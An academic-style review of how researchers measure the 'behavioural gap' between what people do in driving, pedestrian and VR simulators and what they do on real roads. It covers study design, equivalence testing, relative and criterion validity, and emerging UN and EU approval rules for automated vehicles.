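# Validating behavioural data from people who interact with autonomous systems in simulation

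## What the behavioural gap is and why it has to be measured

Engineers who build automated cars and robots need to know how people will behave around these machines, and researchers collect much of that knowledge in simulators. A volunteer sits in a mock-up car in front of screens, or walks around an empty room wearing a virtual-reality (VR) headset, while a computer records what the volunteer does as a simulated machine approaches. The records are useful only to the extent that the volunteer would have done the same in a real street, car or factory. Behavioural validation tests how closely behaviour in the simulator matches behaviour in the real setting.

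*Insertion of real agents behaviors in CARLA autonomous driving simulator* (Martín Serrano, Fernández Llorca and colleagues, 2022) describes a pedestrian crossing set up in CARLA, an open-source simulator for automated driving. Software drives the approaching car, but the pedestrian is a real person wearing a headset and motion sensors. The system copies the person's movements onto an avatar, and the virtual car's simulated cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser light) detect the avatar as they would detect a person in the road. This lets researchers record, from the car's viewpoint, a person stepping in front of an automated car without putting anyone in danger.

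An engineer would like to use that step to train the software in an automated car, which has to predict whether a person at the kerb is about to walk out. The software learns from examples, and dangerous ones are rare in ordinary traffic. When six people tried the system, most reported strong presence, the feeling of being in the virtual place. But some of them also doubted that being run over could harm the avatar, and felt under no real threat. It is unclear whether they would have stepped out at the same moment and pace in front of a real car.

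In a later paper, *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios*, Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) named this problem the behavioural gap, meaning the difference between what people do in a simulated interaction and what they do in the equivalent real one. They argue that VR data are valid only if people behave equivalently in both settings. When they compared behaviour at a real crossing and a virtual copy of it, people were more cautious in the virtual one.

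### The set-ups and the reasons for them

Driving simulators are the oldest of these tools. Blana's 1996 review, *Driving Simulator Validation Studies*, traces them to the Second World War, when armies trained large numbers of people on war machinery. Researchers began using them to study drivers in the early 1960s. A fixed-base simulator keeps the driver's seat still. Knapper, Christoph and colleagues (2015) used one in *Comparing a driving simulator to the real road regarding distracted driving speed*. It had a real car seat, steering wheel and controls, with three screens that covered 180 degrees of the view. A moving-base simulator tilts and shifts the cabin on a platform, so that the driver feels some of the push of braking and cornering. Even the most advanced platforms of Blana's day could produce only limited acceleration.

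Pedestrians need room to walk. A headset shows them the virtual street on a display that moves with the head. A CAVE (cave automatic virtual environment) projects the street onto the walls of a room, and often the floor, and redraws the picture as the person moves. The CAVE-type simulator at the University of Leeds in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* is 9 metres long and 4 metres wide. People in a CAVE can see their own bodies, while people in a headset see an avatar or nothing. A CAVE costs far more than a headset, according to *Simulation for All* (Azimi and Tavakoli, 2025), a guide to building such simulators. Either display can show an invented street or a digital twin, a virtual copy of a particular real place or machine with the same dimensions.

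For the real-world half of a comparison with simulation, researchers often use a test track, a closed road on which they control every vehicle. They may also run a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person operates a system that participants believe to be autonomous. *What Is the Gaze Behavior of Pedestrians* (2020) describes one with a robotic wheelchair that could follow a set route but could not respond to pedestrians, so an experimenter secretly stopped it for them. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), the driver wore a costume in the shape of a car seat and held only the bottom of the steering wheel, so that cyclists rode past what seemed to be an empty car. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) mentions simulator studies with the opposite deception, in which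 participants believe that a human is driving a car that in fact follows a program. Naturalistic data, which are records of people in ordinary life rather than in an experiment, need no deception, but the researcher cannot control the traffic.

The most obvious reason to simulate is safety. When an automated car signals that the driver must resume control (a take-over request), researchers want to know how long the driver needs (the take-over time), and the most important cases are those in which a slow driver would crash. Simulators also give researchers more control, since every driver can follow the same route and meet each event at a known moment. Simulation can save time and labour too. To study when people will cross between two moving cars, Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues (2021), in *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments*, had the cars start 320 metres away on a test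 track, with someone adjusting the distance between them by hand, and then return to the start before the next trial. A virtual reality headset can show the next pair of cars immediately.

Finally, many of the machines do not exist yet. An external display, or eHMI (external human-machine interface), is a set of lights or text on the outside of an automated vehicle that shows other road users what the vehicle will do. Designers have proposed dozens of kinds, and it is much easier to fit them to a virtual car than to build them all.

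### Fidelity, validity and two kinds of agreement

Physical fidelity is how closely the simulator's hardware, images, sound and motion resemble the real thing. Behavioural validity is how closely behaviour in the simulator matches behaviour in the real situation being simulated. Knapper and colleagues credit this distinction to Blaauw's *Driving Experience and Task Demands in Simulator and Instrumented Car* (1982), though Blana finds the same idea in earlier work by Mudd (1968) and McCormick (1970).

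Behavioural validity can be absolute or relative. A measure has absolute validity if its value is about the same in simulation and in reality. It has relative validity if a change of condition shifts behaviour in the same direction, and by a similar proportion, in both. In a hypothetical example, a new road marking makes drivers on a real road slow from 50 to 40 km/h. If drivers in a simulator slow from 51 to 41 km/h, the simulator has absolute validity for speed at that marking. If they slow from 60 to 48 km/h, it has only relative validity, because they drive faster than they would on the road but the marking still reduces their speed by a fifth. If they stay at 60 km/h, it has neither kind of validity.

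"About the same" is vague unless researchers state how large a difference they would tolerate. Blana complained that they were declaring their simulators absolutely valid without doing so. One way to make them state it is to require an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.

Blaauw's experiment shows that a measure can have relative validity without absolute validity. Novice and experienced drivers drove along a straight road, both in a fixed-base simulator at the Dutch research institute TNO and in an instrumented car. Their speed control showed good absolute and relative validity, but their lane keeping showed only relative validity. Blaauw attributed this to the simulator's fixed base, which meant that drivers could not feel the car drifting sideways. Kaptein, Theeuwes and van der Horst (1996), in *Driving simulator validity*, surveyed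 the existing validation studies and set out the distinction for simulators in general. In mid-level simulators, they found absolute validity for route choice but only relative validity for lane keeping and speed, although speed had shown good absolute validity in Blaauw's simulator.

### The premise that a simulator cannot supply

Suppose that volunteers in a headset start to cross sooner when an automated car shows a green light, and that the manufacturer decides to put the light on its cars. The reasoning runs as follows:

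1. In the simulator, people started to cross sooner when the car showed a green light.
2. The light changes the moment at which people start to cross in a street as it does in the simulator.
3. So people in a street will start to cross sooner when the car shows a green light.

The experiment supports only step 1. Step 2 is about how people behave in streets, and testing another thousand volunteers in the headset would not make it more likely to be true, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of what people do in the headset. Supporting step 2 requires observing people in a street, or at least in a setting closer to a street than the simulator is.

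Researchers often appeal to realism instead of measuring the gap. *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026), a study of lights and sounds for deaf and hard-of-hearing pedestrians, bases its case for validity on realistic vehicles, a familiar task and a typical road layout. It concedes that its simplified traffic makes the results less true to life, and relies on other researchers' earlier comparisons with video and browser-based simulations. *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (2026) relies on questionnaires about simulator sickness, presence, trust in the virtual shuttle bus and habits as a pedestrian. The answers are useful, but a person can feel fully present in a virtual street and still walk through it differently than they would through a real one.

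Blana calls this kind of evidence face validity, meaning that the simulator looks valid to the people who drive it or pay for it, and insists in the review that it cannot replace a measured comparison. Published comparisons support this. Wynne, Beanland and Salmon (2019), in *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies*, found that simulators reached absolute or relative validity in about half of the studies and failed in a third, with no straightforward relation between a simulator's fidelity and its validity. Realism does sometimes help. In *An Objective Assessment of the Utility of a Driving Simulator* (2018), a study of driving on slippery roads, behaviour became less like real driving when the researchers switched off the cabin's motion. But when the U.S. Department of Transportation had people drive three simulators with and without motion, it found no consistent effect.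 Realism may make step 2 more likely to be true, but the step still has to be checked.

A simulator can match real behaviour on one measure and not on another. In a crossing study, Schneider and colleagues asked 30 people in a CAVE, 30 in a headset and 30 on a test track to step forward whenever the time between two approaching cars seemed long enough to cross. People accepted 47.5% of the openings on the track, 45.0% in the CAVE and 36.0% in the headset. At the person's normal walking speed, 3.8% of the accepted crossings on the track would have ended in a collision, compared with 11.5% in the CAVE and 2.8% in the headset. The CAVE was closer to the track on accepted openings and the headset was closer on collisions, so checking either measure alone would have been misleading. Some of the difference may come from the samples, because each setting had different participants and the track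 was in Germany while both simulators were in France.

The gap also varies with the task. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a survey of the field, highlights one comparison of an advanced simulator with the road that found absolute validity only in situations of medium to high demand. The gap can vary with the person too. Blaauw's simulator distinguished novices from experienced drivers more sharply than the real car did, so the gap differed between the two groups. For such reasons, Mullen, Charlton and colleagues advise in *Simulator Validity* (2011) that researchers validate each simulator for the group of drivers they will test in it. Wynne and colleagues, whom *Portobello* (2024) quotes with approval, likewise ask researchers to produce evidence for their own simulator instead of relying on evidence from others.

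### What each use of the data requires

How much agreement is enough depends on what someone wants to do with the data.

Choosing between two designs requires relative validity. If a manufacturer wants to know whether pedestrians respond sooner to display A or display B, it hardly matters that everyone walks more slowly in a headset, as long as the same display works better in the headset and in the street. The size of the advantage also matters if the better display costs more. This is the least demanding use, but simulators can fail even here. *Feel the Presence* (2026) describes a VR replication of a study on whether people would keep a secret for a human or robotic tour guide. Participants in VR were more likely to keep it for the non-social robot, which contradicted the original result.

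In the crossing study, people in both simulators accepted significantly more openings when the cars drove faster, but on the test track the increase was not significant. A planner comparing two speed limits in the simulators would therefore find an effect that the track had not established. Still, the track estimate was in the same direction and about two-thirds as large, so the simulators may have exaggerated a real effect.

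Setting a number, such as how early a car must warn its driver, needs absolute validity. The simulator has to reproduce the spread of response times as well as their average, because the warning must also suit slow drivers. Suppose that drivers take 2.5 seconds on average to respond both in the simulator and on the road, but that the standard deviation is 0.5 seconds in the simulator and 1.0 on the road. If the times follow a bell curve, a warning 3.3 seconds ahead is early enough for 95% of drivers in the simulator, but too late for about one driver in five on the road. This simulator would have perfect absolute validity for the mean and still lead to a dangerous warning system. Mullen and colleagues judge relative validity sufficient for most research, training and assessment, but they expect that anyone who needs absolute values will generally have to measure them on the road.

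Training or testing a model that predicts people's behaviour is the most demanding use, and the one that the recorded step in CARLA is for. The model learns from the whole distribution of crossings, including rare and hasty ones, and from the movement itself, such as when the foot leaves the kerb. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (2024) already takes this approach, using VR recordings of 60 people in each country, who each made 60 trips along or across a virtual street. Schneider and colleagues found that people on the test track mostly set off before the first car had completely passed, while people in the simulators typically set off as it passed or, when the cars were faster, after it. A model trained on the simulator data would expect pedestrians to step out later than they do, which is more dangerous in a car's software than expecting them too early.

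The natural check on this use is to train the model on simulated behaviour and test it on real behaviour. *LocoVR* (2024) does this for people walking indoors. Models trained on its VR recordings predicted people's paths in physical rooms better than models trained on two datasets that other researchers had collected in physical spaces. This is good evidence that the VR data are useful, but it does not show that the gap is zero, because a larger or more varied dataset can produce better predictions despite a gap. The test also did not cover behaviour that depends on judging the speed of a car.

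### When no real test is ethical

Much of this research takes place in simulators because the real test is out of the question, which makes the gap hard to measure. It would be unethical to send people who have lost half of their visual field across a busy road as an experiment, so *Virtual street crossing and scanning behavior in people with hemianopia* used VR. Knapper and colleagues add that, strictly speaking, researchers ought to validate every task on every simulator, but doing so would remove most of the reasons for having simulators, namely cost and safety.

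The objection is partly right. When the alternative is no data, evidence from an unvalidated simulator is usually better than a guess, and a rule against using it would leave engineers guessing about the moments when people get hurt. But the ethical argument only justifies not staging the collision; it does not establish step 2. *Time at the curb, not the rate of head scanning* (Erkat-Cohen, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) found that adults with severe-to-profound visual impairment took 1.82 times as long to step off a virtual kerb as people with normal sight. The virtual cars made no sound, though, and the ratio might be quite different on a real street, where these pedestrians could listen for traffic.

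The argument also does not excuse leaving out the comparisons that researchers can make safely, and with some ingenuity they can make many. In *Road crossing decisions in real and virtual environments*, Feldstein and Dyszak (2020) had 30 people face an approaching vehicle, both in reality and in VR, and step back at the moment when crossing no longer seemed safe. This meant that nobody had to walk in front of the car. Because the same people did both (a within-subjects design), differences between samples could not explain the result. *Evaluation of an assistance system supporting older pedestrians' road crossing* combined a VR experiment that included traffic with a field test in a quiet zone that had very little.

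A match between simulator and real behaviour on a safe task may not carry over to a dangerous one. If people behave differently in simulators mainly because nothing can hurt them, the gap will be widest in the emergencies that nobody can stage, and comparisons on mild tasks will make simulators look better than they are. The finding that one simulator matched the road best in demanding situations is some evidence against this, but handling a demanding junction is not the same as facing a car that may hit you. Staged real tests do not settle the question because they tend to leave out the danger too. *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) criticises an earlier Wizard of Oz study at a crosswalk because the pedestrian never crossed in front of the vehicle. An engineer choosing an emergency warning time can add a safety margin to the simulator's figure, but needs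 a measured gap from some milder event to judge how large that margin should be.

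## How to tell whether simulated and real behaviour agree

To measure the behavioural gap, a researcher needs two sets of data that differ only in the setting, and a rule for deciding when they agree. Such data are hard to get because people change as an experiment goes on and a virtual road never quite matches the real one. The rule is hard to set because the usual statistical test does not show whether the data agree.

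### Setting up the comparison

A within-subjects design is attractive mainly because it needs fewer people than a between-subjects design, which tests different people in each setting. Someone who habitually crosses late will do so both in the simulator and in the street, and subtracting one crossing time from the other removes the effect of that habit. How much this helps depends on r, the correlation between people's scores in the two settings. If the scores have a standard deviation of s in both, each person's difference between settings has a standard deviation of s√(2(1 − r)). At r = 0.5, a within-subjects study needs a quarter as many people in total as a between-subjects study with the same precision.

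Using different people in the simulator and on the road can still be the better choice, because the real-world data can then come from ordinary drivers who are not taking part in an experiment. In *Validation of a driving simulator for speed research on two-lane rural roads*, Higuera de Frutos, Sáez Torner and Castro Malpica compared 34 volunteers driving a simulated Spanish road with 939 laser speed readings from cars on six curves of the real one. With this method, however, any difference between the two groups might come from the volunteers rather than the simulator. Only one of the twelve more recent validation studies that Blana compared used genuine road users.

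In within-subjects designs, the first drive affects the second. Blana reports that in Blaauw's validation experiment, drivers who began in the instrumented car averaged 104.1 km/h there and then 109.8 km/h in the simulator. Drivers who began in the simulator averaged 101.2 km/h there and then 107.0 km/h in the car. If everyone had started in the car, the simulator would have seemed to make people drive 5.7 km/h faster. If everyone had started in the simulator, it would have seemed to make them drive 5.8 km/h slower. Averaged over the two orders, the difference in speed almost vanishes, but drivers weaved more in the simulator whichever came first.

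Alternating whether people drive the simulator or the car first works if the carry-over is about equal in both directions. If an hour in the simulator changes how people drive a car, but an hour in the car does not change how they drive the simulator, the average difference between the two is biased. The researcher can then trust only each person's first drive, which leaves a between-subjects study with half the data.

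Sometimes it is impractical to alternate which test comes first. Veldstra, Bosker and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance*, gave 24 drivers a placebo or one of two doses of THC, the active substance in cannabis, and had them drive on a motorway and then in a simulator. Because the motorway always came first, the drivers were tested there two to four hours after the dose and in the simulator four to five hours after it. A weaker drug effect in the simulator could therefore be due to the simulator itself, fatigue, practice or the later testing time.

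The task has to match too. In one part of that experiment, drivers followed a lead car that repeatedly slowed down and sped up. Each cycle took 50 seconds on the motorway and 20 to 40 seconds in the simulator, where the traffic was also slower. Drivers reacted differently in the two settings, but we can't tell how much of the difference came from the simulator and how much from the quicker cycles. Blana lists other mismatches that researchers have blamed for differences in speed, including different instructions, volunteers used to different speed limits, and a digital speedometer in the simulator where the car had a dial.

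With automated vehicles, the instructions matter even more because most people have never used one. *How to Design Valid Simulator Studies for Investigating User Experience* warns that if participants hear that a car has radar, some will expect it to cope with fog and others will not. Hock, Kraus and colleagues advise telling people what the system can and cannot do instead of how it works. A validation study should use the same words in the simulator and on the road. Hock and colleagues also report that simulator sickness stops between 5% and 30% of participants from finishing. A researcher who drops these people from the simulator data but keeps them in the road data is comparing two different groups.

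The next step is to choose what to measure. Speed, distance and timing are the most common measures, and simulated and real behaviour can agree on one but not another. Himmels, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations Towards a Common Understanding of Driving Simulator Validity*, describe a simulator in which the type of display changed how far away drivers could read a traffic sign and how they approached a speed-limit sign, but made no significant difference to how they approached a stop sign. A simulator with a blurry display might therefore be adequate for studying how drivers approach stop signs but not speed-limit signs. Gaze needs particular care because a headset shows a narrower view than the naked eye has, so people may turn their heads to see what they would notice from the corner of an eye in the street.

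Questionnaires are useful when the same question makes sense in both settings, such as how safe a person felt while crossing. Ratings of realism have no real-world counterpart. About 85% of the Spanish volunteers rated the realism of the virtual road and its surroundings as medium or high, but the volunteers' speeds on the tightest curve were more than twice as spread out as those of real traffic.

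Finally, the researcher has to extract the measure the same way from both recordings. In *Comparing Truck Driving Performance in a Simulator and Instrumented Vehicle*, the real and simulated trucks carried the same recording equipment, so a difference in instruments was unlikely to explain why drivers left their lane 0.48 times a minute in the simulator and 0.19 times on the road. Blana describes an experiment that recorded responses differently in the two settings. People judged the last safe moment to turn in front of an oncoming car, and they pressed a pedal from behind the wheel in the simulator but a hand-held button from the passenger seat on the road.

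In pedestrian studies, simulated and real behaviour can appear to differ because the two recordings define the same event differently. Suppose a headset records a person's position 90 times a second in the simulation, while a camera films the real crossing at 25 frames a second. "The moment of stepping out" might mean the first forward movement of the head in one recording and a foot crossing the kerb line in the other. People lean before they step, so this alone could create a gap of several tenths of a second. Researchers can avoid this by choosing one definition that both recordings can support, reducing both to the same rate, and running the same program on each.

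### Why "no significant difference" does not show agreement

Most researchers run a significance test, which assumes that the true difference between simulated and real behaviour is zero. The test computes the p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if that assumption were right. A small p-value is evidence against the assumption, but a large one is not evidence for it, because a small or noisy study will usually produce a large p-value even if the behaviours differ.

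Himmels, Weigl and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing driving simulator validity*, searched the literature and found that most studies had inferred that a simulator was valid from a non-significant result. The same mistake appears in *Speed perception and actual speed in a driving simulator and real world*, which even defines absolute validity as the lack of a statistically significant difference.

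Treating the lack of a significant difference as proof of validity makes a simulator more likely to pass when researchers test fewer people or test them carelessly. The significance threshold also affects the result. Blana notes that one team raised it from the usual 0.05 to 0.10, reasoning that missing a real difference would be worse than reporting a false one. Another team used 0.01, which makes differences harder to find and validity easier to claim.

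The Spanish data show how the choice of test can change the conclusion. For each of six curves, Higuera de Frutos and colleagues calculated the 85th percentile of speed, which 85% of drivers do not exceed. It averaged 105.3 km/h on the road and 113.3 km/h in the simulator. They found no significant difference between the two sets of values and concluded that both could come from the same population. But their test treated the sets as unrelated, although each simulator value has a matching road value from the same curve. When the values are paired by curve, the differences average 8.0 km/h with a standard deviation of 6.5 km/h. That gives a t value of 3.0, above the 2.57 needed for significance with six pairs. The paired test is also rough, because the same volunteers drove all six curves, but it suggests that speeds in the simulator and on the road differ.

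### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on showing that simulated and real behaviour agree. The researcher sets a margin, Δ, the largest tolerable gap, and tests the hypothesis that the true gap is at least that large. The simulator passes only if the data make such a gap implausible. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the simplest version, the two one-sided tests. Researchers developed equivalence testing to show that a new, cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

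Take an invented study in which people step off a kerb both in VR and on a test track. For each person, the researcher subtracts the response time on the track from the response time in VR. Call the average of these differences d, their standard deviation s and the number of people n. The ordinary significance test uses

t = d / (s/√n)

and asks whether t is far from zero. The equivalence test replaces the comparison with zero by comparisons with the two ends of the margin:

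t₁ = (d + Δ) / (s/√n)

t₂ = (d − Δ) / (s/√n)

A large positive t₁ rules out a gap below −Δ, and a large negative t₂ rules out a gap above +Δ. The researcher may claim equivalence only if both tests succeed. Suppose d is 0.3 seconds, s is 0.9 seconds and the margin Δ is 0.5 seconds. The table shows the results for 18 and 60 people, with the value each t must reach at the 5% level in brackets.

| | 18 people | 60 people |
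|---|---|---|
| Standard error, s/√n | 0.21 s | 0.12 s |
| t, against zero | 1.41 (2.11) | 2.58 (2.00) |
| t₁, against −0.5 s | 3.77 (1.74) | 6.89 (1.67) |
| t₂, against +0.5 s | −0.94 (−1.74) | −1.72 (−1.67) |
| 90% interval for the gap | −0.07 to 0.67 s | 0.11 to 0.49 s |
| Difference shown? | No | Yes |
| Equivalence shown? | No | Yes |

With 18 people, the study doesn't show whether VR and the track agree, since the gap could be zero or two-thirds of a second, though the conventional reading would be that they do. With 60 people, the gap is real but small enough to tolerate. The settings are equivalent if the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin, which gives the same result as the two one-sided tests. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in its own tail.

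The study of 60 was also lucky to demonstrate equivalence, because a study of that size does so only about half the time if the true gap is 0.3 seconds. An 80% chance takes about 125 people at that gap, or about 30 if the true gap is zero. The validation studies in Blana's comparison had 20 participants on average. With 20 people and this much variation, a researcher has an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence only for a margin of about 0.6 seconds or wider, even if the simulator is perfect.

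The conclusion then depends on the margin. Lakens proposes that psychologists with no theoretical or practical basis for choosing a margin should use the smallest effect that their sample can reliably detect. This is a poor rule for simulators, because a small study would get a wide margin, and the simulator could pass despite a gap that no engineer would accept. Simulator researchers usually have a practical basis for choosing one. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in half a second, so whether 0.5 seconds is tolerable depends on whether the car's software can tolerate a 7-metre error in predicting the car's position when the pedestrian steps out. The researcher has to set the margin before seeing the data, because a margin chosen afterwards can be made to fit any result.

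Himmels, Weigl and colleagues recommend either equivalence tests or Bayes factors, and *Improving Inferences About Null Effects With Bayes Factors And Equivalence Tests*, by Lakens, McLatchie and colleagues, explains both. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are if the gap is zero with how probable they are under a stated alternative. If the alternative is that the gap follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, the 18-person data are about equally probable under both hypotheses, so that study was uninformative. The 60-person data are about five times as probable under the alternative as under a zero gap. A Bayes factor doesn't show whether the gap is tolerable, so validation still needs a margin. Its value also depends on the alternative the researcher chose.

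The word "equivalence" sometimes refers to a different procedure. Veldstra and colleagues asked whether the effect of alcohol at the legally relevant level of 0.5 grams per litre lay within the 95% interval for the effect of THC, and counted THC's effect as clinically relevant if it did. A noisy simulator widens this interval and makes it more likely to include the alcohol effect, whereas noise makes equivalence harder to claim in the two one-sided tests.

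### Relative validity as an interaction

Relative validity concerns the effect of a treatment, such as a new road marking or a dose of a drug. Researchers assess it by estimating the treatment's effect in simulation minus its effect in reality, which statisticians call an interaction. If this difference is zero, the simulator reproduces the effect exactly.

The researcher must first decide whether to compare effects in absolute units or as proportions. The earlier hypothetical marking slowed drivers from 50 to 40 km/h on the road and from 60 to 48 km/h in the simulator. The effect was 10 km/h on the road and 12 km/h in the simulator, so the interaction is −2 km/h. As a proportion, the interaction is zero, because drivers slowed by a fifth in both settings. Taking logarithms of the speeds before the analysis gives the proportional comparison.

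Testing whether a treatment has the same effect in simulation and in reality (an interaction) takes far more data than testing whether behaviour differs between the two settings. If 80 people are each tested once, with 40 in each setting, the standard error of the difference between settings is s√(2/40), or 0.22s, where s is the standard deviation of the measurements. Comparing the treatment's effects requires four groups of 20 (with and without the treatment, in each setting). Noise from all four groups raises the standard error to s√(4/20), or 0.45s, which is twice as large, so matching the precision of the simple comparison would take four times as many people. The margin usually has to be narrower as well. If a road marking slows drivers by 10 km/h, ruling out a simulator error of half that size requires a margin of 5 km/h, and halving any margin quadruples the required sample again.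 Testing the same people in all four conditions helps, but it does not remove the noise in each measurement.

Veldstra and colleagues had only enough data for a weak test. Their main measure was weaving, the standard deviation of the car's position in its lane. The lower dose of THC increased it by 1.4 cm on the road and 0.9 cm in the simulator, and the higher dose by 2.5 cm and 3.0 cm. The interaction between THC and setting was not significant, but with so little data this does not show that the simulator and the road agree. When the team analysed the settings separately, the lower dose had a significant effect on the road but not in the simulator. This does not show a disagreement either, because one effect can be significant and another not when the two hardly differ.

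In the car-following task, the lower dose lengthened drivers' reactions to the lead car by 0.95 seconds on the road but only 0.12 seconds in the simulator. Despite this difference of more than 0.8 seconds, the interaction was again not significant (p = 0.40). Judging by the degrees of freedom in one of the tests, only about eleven drivers had complete data. Treating the non-significant interaction as proof of relative validity would have meant accepting a simulator that missed most of the effect. Veldstra and colleagues instead concluded that car following in the simulator did not correspond to car following on the road.

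Some researchers require only that an effect have the same direction in simulation and in reality. This is a very weak test, because a simulator whose results were unrelated to reality would get the direction of a single effect right half the time.

### Individuals and whole distributions

Average behaviour in the simulator and in reality can agree even if the simulator can't be used to predict what a particular person will do. Criterion validity is whether a person's score in the simulator predicts their score in reality. It matters most when judging individuals, for instance when deciding who is fit to drive. Ouimet, Bédard and Bergeron, in *Using driving simulation to predict road speed choice by young male drivers*, set out to test whether the speed that young men choose in a simulator predicts their speed on the road, and whether it does so better than a questionnaire. The comparison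 is useful because a questionnaire is much cheaper.

A simulator can have criterion validity even when its average results differ from those in the real world. In *Validation of a moving base driving simulator for motion sickness research*, people solved Sudoku puzzles while riding in a car and in a simulator. They felt sicker in the car, but those who felt sickest in one tended to feel sickest in the other, with a correlation of 0.57. The simulator score accounts for about a third of the variation in car sickness between people. The reported p-value of 0.004 implies about two dozen participants, and with a sample that small the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

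A low correlation does not always discredit the simulator. Blaauw found small correlations but pointed out that the drivers within each group were similar, which left little variation to predict. If the motion-sickness study had recruited people whose simulator scores were only half as spread out, the same underlying relationship would have produced a correlation of about 0.33. Chance variation within each person also limits the correlation. If people's scores on two drives in the same car correlate at only 0.7, and the same is true in the simulator, the correlation between the car and the simulator cannot be expected to exceed 0.7. A researcher can find this limit by testing everyone twice in each setting.

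Two other correlations do not compare each person's simulated behaviour with their real behaviour. One, used by a team in Blana's review, correlates group averages across conditions, which bears on relative validity. The other sorts the response times from each setting before correlating them, so it pairs the fastest simulated response with the fastest real one, even if different people made them.

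Averages can also agree when the distributions differ, which matters for training prediction models. Blana observes that studies tend to find small or non-significant differences in average speed between simulator and road, but significant differences in the variation in speed. In the Spanish study, the average speed on the tightest curve was 77.7 km/h in the simulator and 74.7 km/h on the road, but the standard deviations were 19.6 and 8.5 km/h. The simulator's 15th percentile was 5 km/h too low and its 85th percentile was 15 km/h too high, so a road engineer who relied on the 85th percentile would have been misled.

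The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common tool here, measures the largest vertical distance between two cumulative curves. Higuera de Frutos and colleagues found a significant difference on only one of the six road curves with this test, but on five when they tested the standard deviations directly. With 32 drivers in the simulator and about 150 on the road, the cumulative curves have to be about 26 percentage points apart somewhere for the test to find a significant difference. The test is especially poor at detecting differences among the slowest and fastest drivers, where the cumulative curves meet. Fisher's method combines the p-values of several tests into one, which can pool weak evidence of a difference, but it cannot turn a failure to find a difference into evidence of agreement.

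Comparing chosen percentiles directly, each with its own interval and margin, is more informative but again requires a larger sample. In a study of 20 people, the 95th percentile of response time is roughly the slowest person's time.

### How much agreement is enough

Many simulator researchers hold that relative validity is enough, and they often cite Törnros (1998), *Driving behaviour in a real and a simulated road tunnel*. In that study, 20 people drove through a real tunnel and a simulated copy. They drove faster in the copy, so Törnros judged absolute validity not quite satisfactory. But hiding the speedometer raised speeds by a similar small amount in both tunnels, and the difference in speed between the two lanes was also similar. Veldstra and colleagues reason that relative validity is enough because research questions are usually about the effect of one thing on another, not the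 exact values of drivers' behaviour.

A simulator that reproduces the size of an effect, but not the absolute values, is good enough when the effect itself is the answer. For example, a simulated tunnel can show whether drivers slow down without a speedometer. It is not good enough when the consequences depend on a threshold, as they do in a collision. Suppose that a new warning sound shortens drivers' response time by 0.3 seconds both in a simulator and on the road. Without the sound, drivers respond in 2.0 seconds on average in the simulator and 2.5 seconds on the road. In each setting, times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, and a driver who takes longer than 2.3 seconds crashes. The sound then cuts crashes from 23% to 7% of drivers in the simulator, and from 69% to 40% on the road. Although the simulator reproduces the effect on response time exactly, it understates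 both the number of crashes that the sound prevents and how dangerous the system remains with it.

Researchers may also be applying the weaker standard too loosely. The studies that Blana compared found relative validity in cheap, mid-priced and expensive simulators alike. With around 20 people in a typical study, and non-significant results counted as agreement, it would have been hard for any simulator to fail, though simulators may really be that good at reproducing effects.

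Himmels, Fischer and colleagues argue that validity should be judged only for the intended use, and that the acceptable uncertainty depends on the risk attached to the decision. This seems right, and it makes the dispute over relative validity less important, because the intended use determines which quantity needs a margin and how narrow that margin must be. If the gap between simulator and road values is stable, a formula can correct for it, but fitting that formula requires the real-world data that simulation was meant to replace.

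### What the approval rules require

Himmels, Fischer and colleagues point out that aviation has an official manual specifying what kind of simulator each use requires, and that driving simulators have no such standard. But vehicle regulators have begun to demand evidence about simulation from manufacturers seeking approval for automated vehicles. The European Union rules for fully automated vehicles include criteria for assessing validation results from "virtual toolchains", the linked simulation programs a manufacturer uses to test a vehicle. The United Nations has an annex on the credibility of such toolchains in its regulation on driver assistance systems that help steer and control speed while the driver stays responsible.

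On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) notified governments of a draft of a wider regulation on automated driving, No. 185. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. The regulation would require manufacturers to ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

The rules concern the credibility of the manufacturer's tools and set no test of whether volunteers in a simulator behave as they would on the road. The EU passage that introduces the credibility criteria mentions traffic scenarios, the manufacturer's safety concept and data from vehicles in use, but not human participants. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) treats interaction between the automated system and its users as a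 separate subject from the credibility of simulation. A manufacturer could satisfy an assessor that its virtual brakes and cameras are accurate without comparing drivers' take-over times in the simulator and on the road.

UNECE's *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) offers the most promising opening for addressing the gap between simulated and real behaviour. It would have manufacturers document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations, and an unmeasured behavioural gap is plainly a limitation of any toolchain that has a person in it. But the new regulation is unlikely to give approval authorities a numerical margin for that gap. Its drafters told UNECE's vehicle forum in March 2026 that it relies more on a manufacturer's safety management, documented safety case and monitoring of vehicles on the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A company that uses simulator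 data about people would probably have to propose a margin itself and defend it in the safety case.

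## The same drivers in a simulator and on the road

Most of the evidence on the behavioural gap comes from drivers, because researchers have compared simulated with real driving since at least the 1970s. Later studies followed the pattern of Blaauw's 1982 experiment with novice and experienced drivers. Blaauw also varied the instructions, either requiring drivers to hold their speed and lane accurately or letting them choose how accurate to be. Lane keeping had only relative validity because drivers could not feel the simulated car sliding sideways, although they easily noticed when it rotated.

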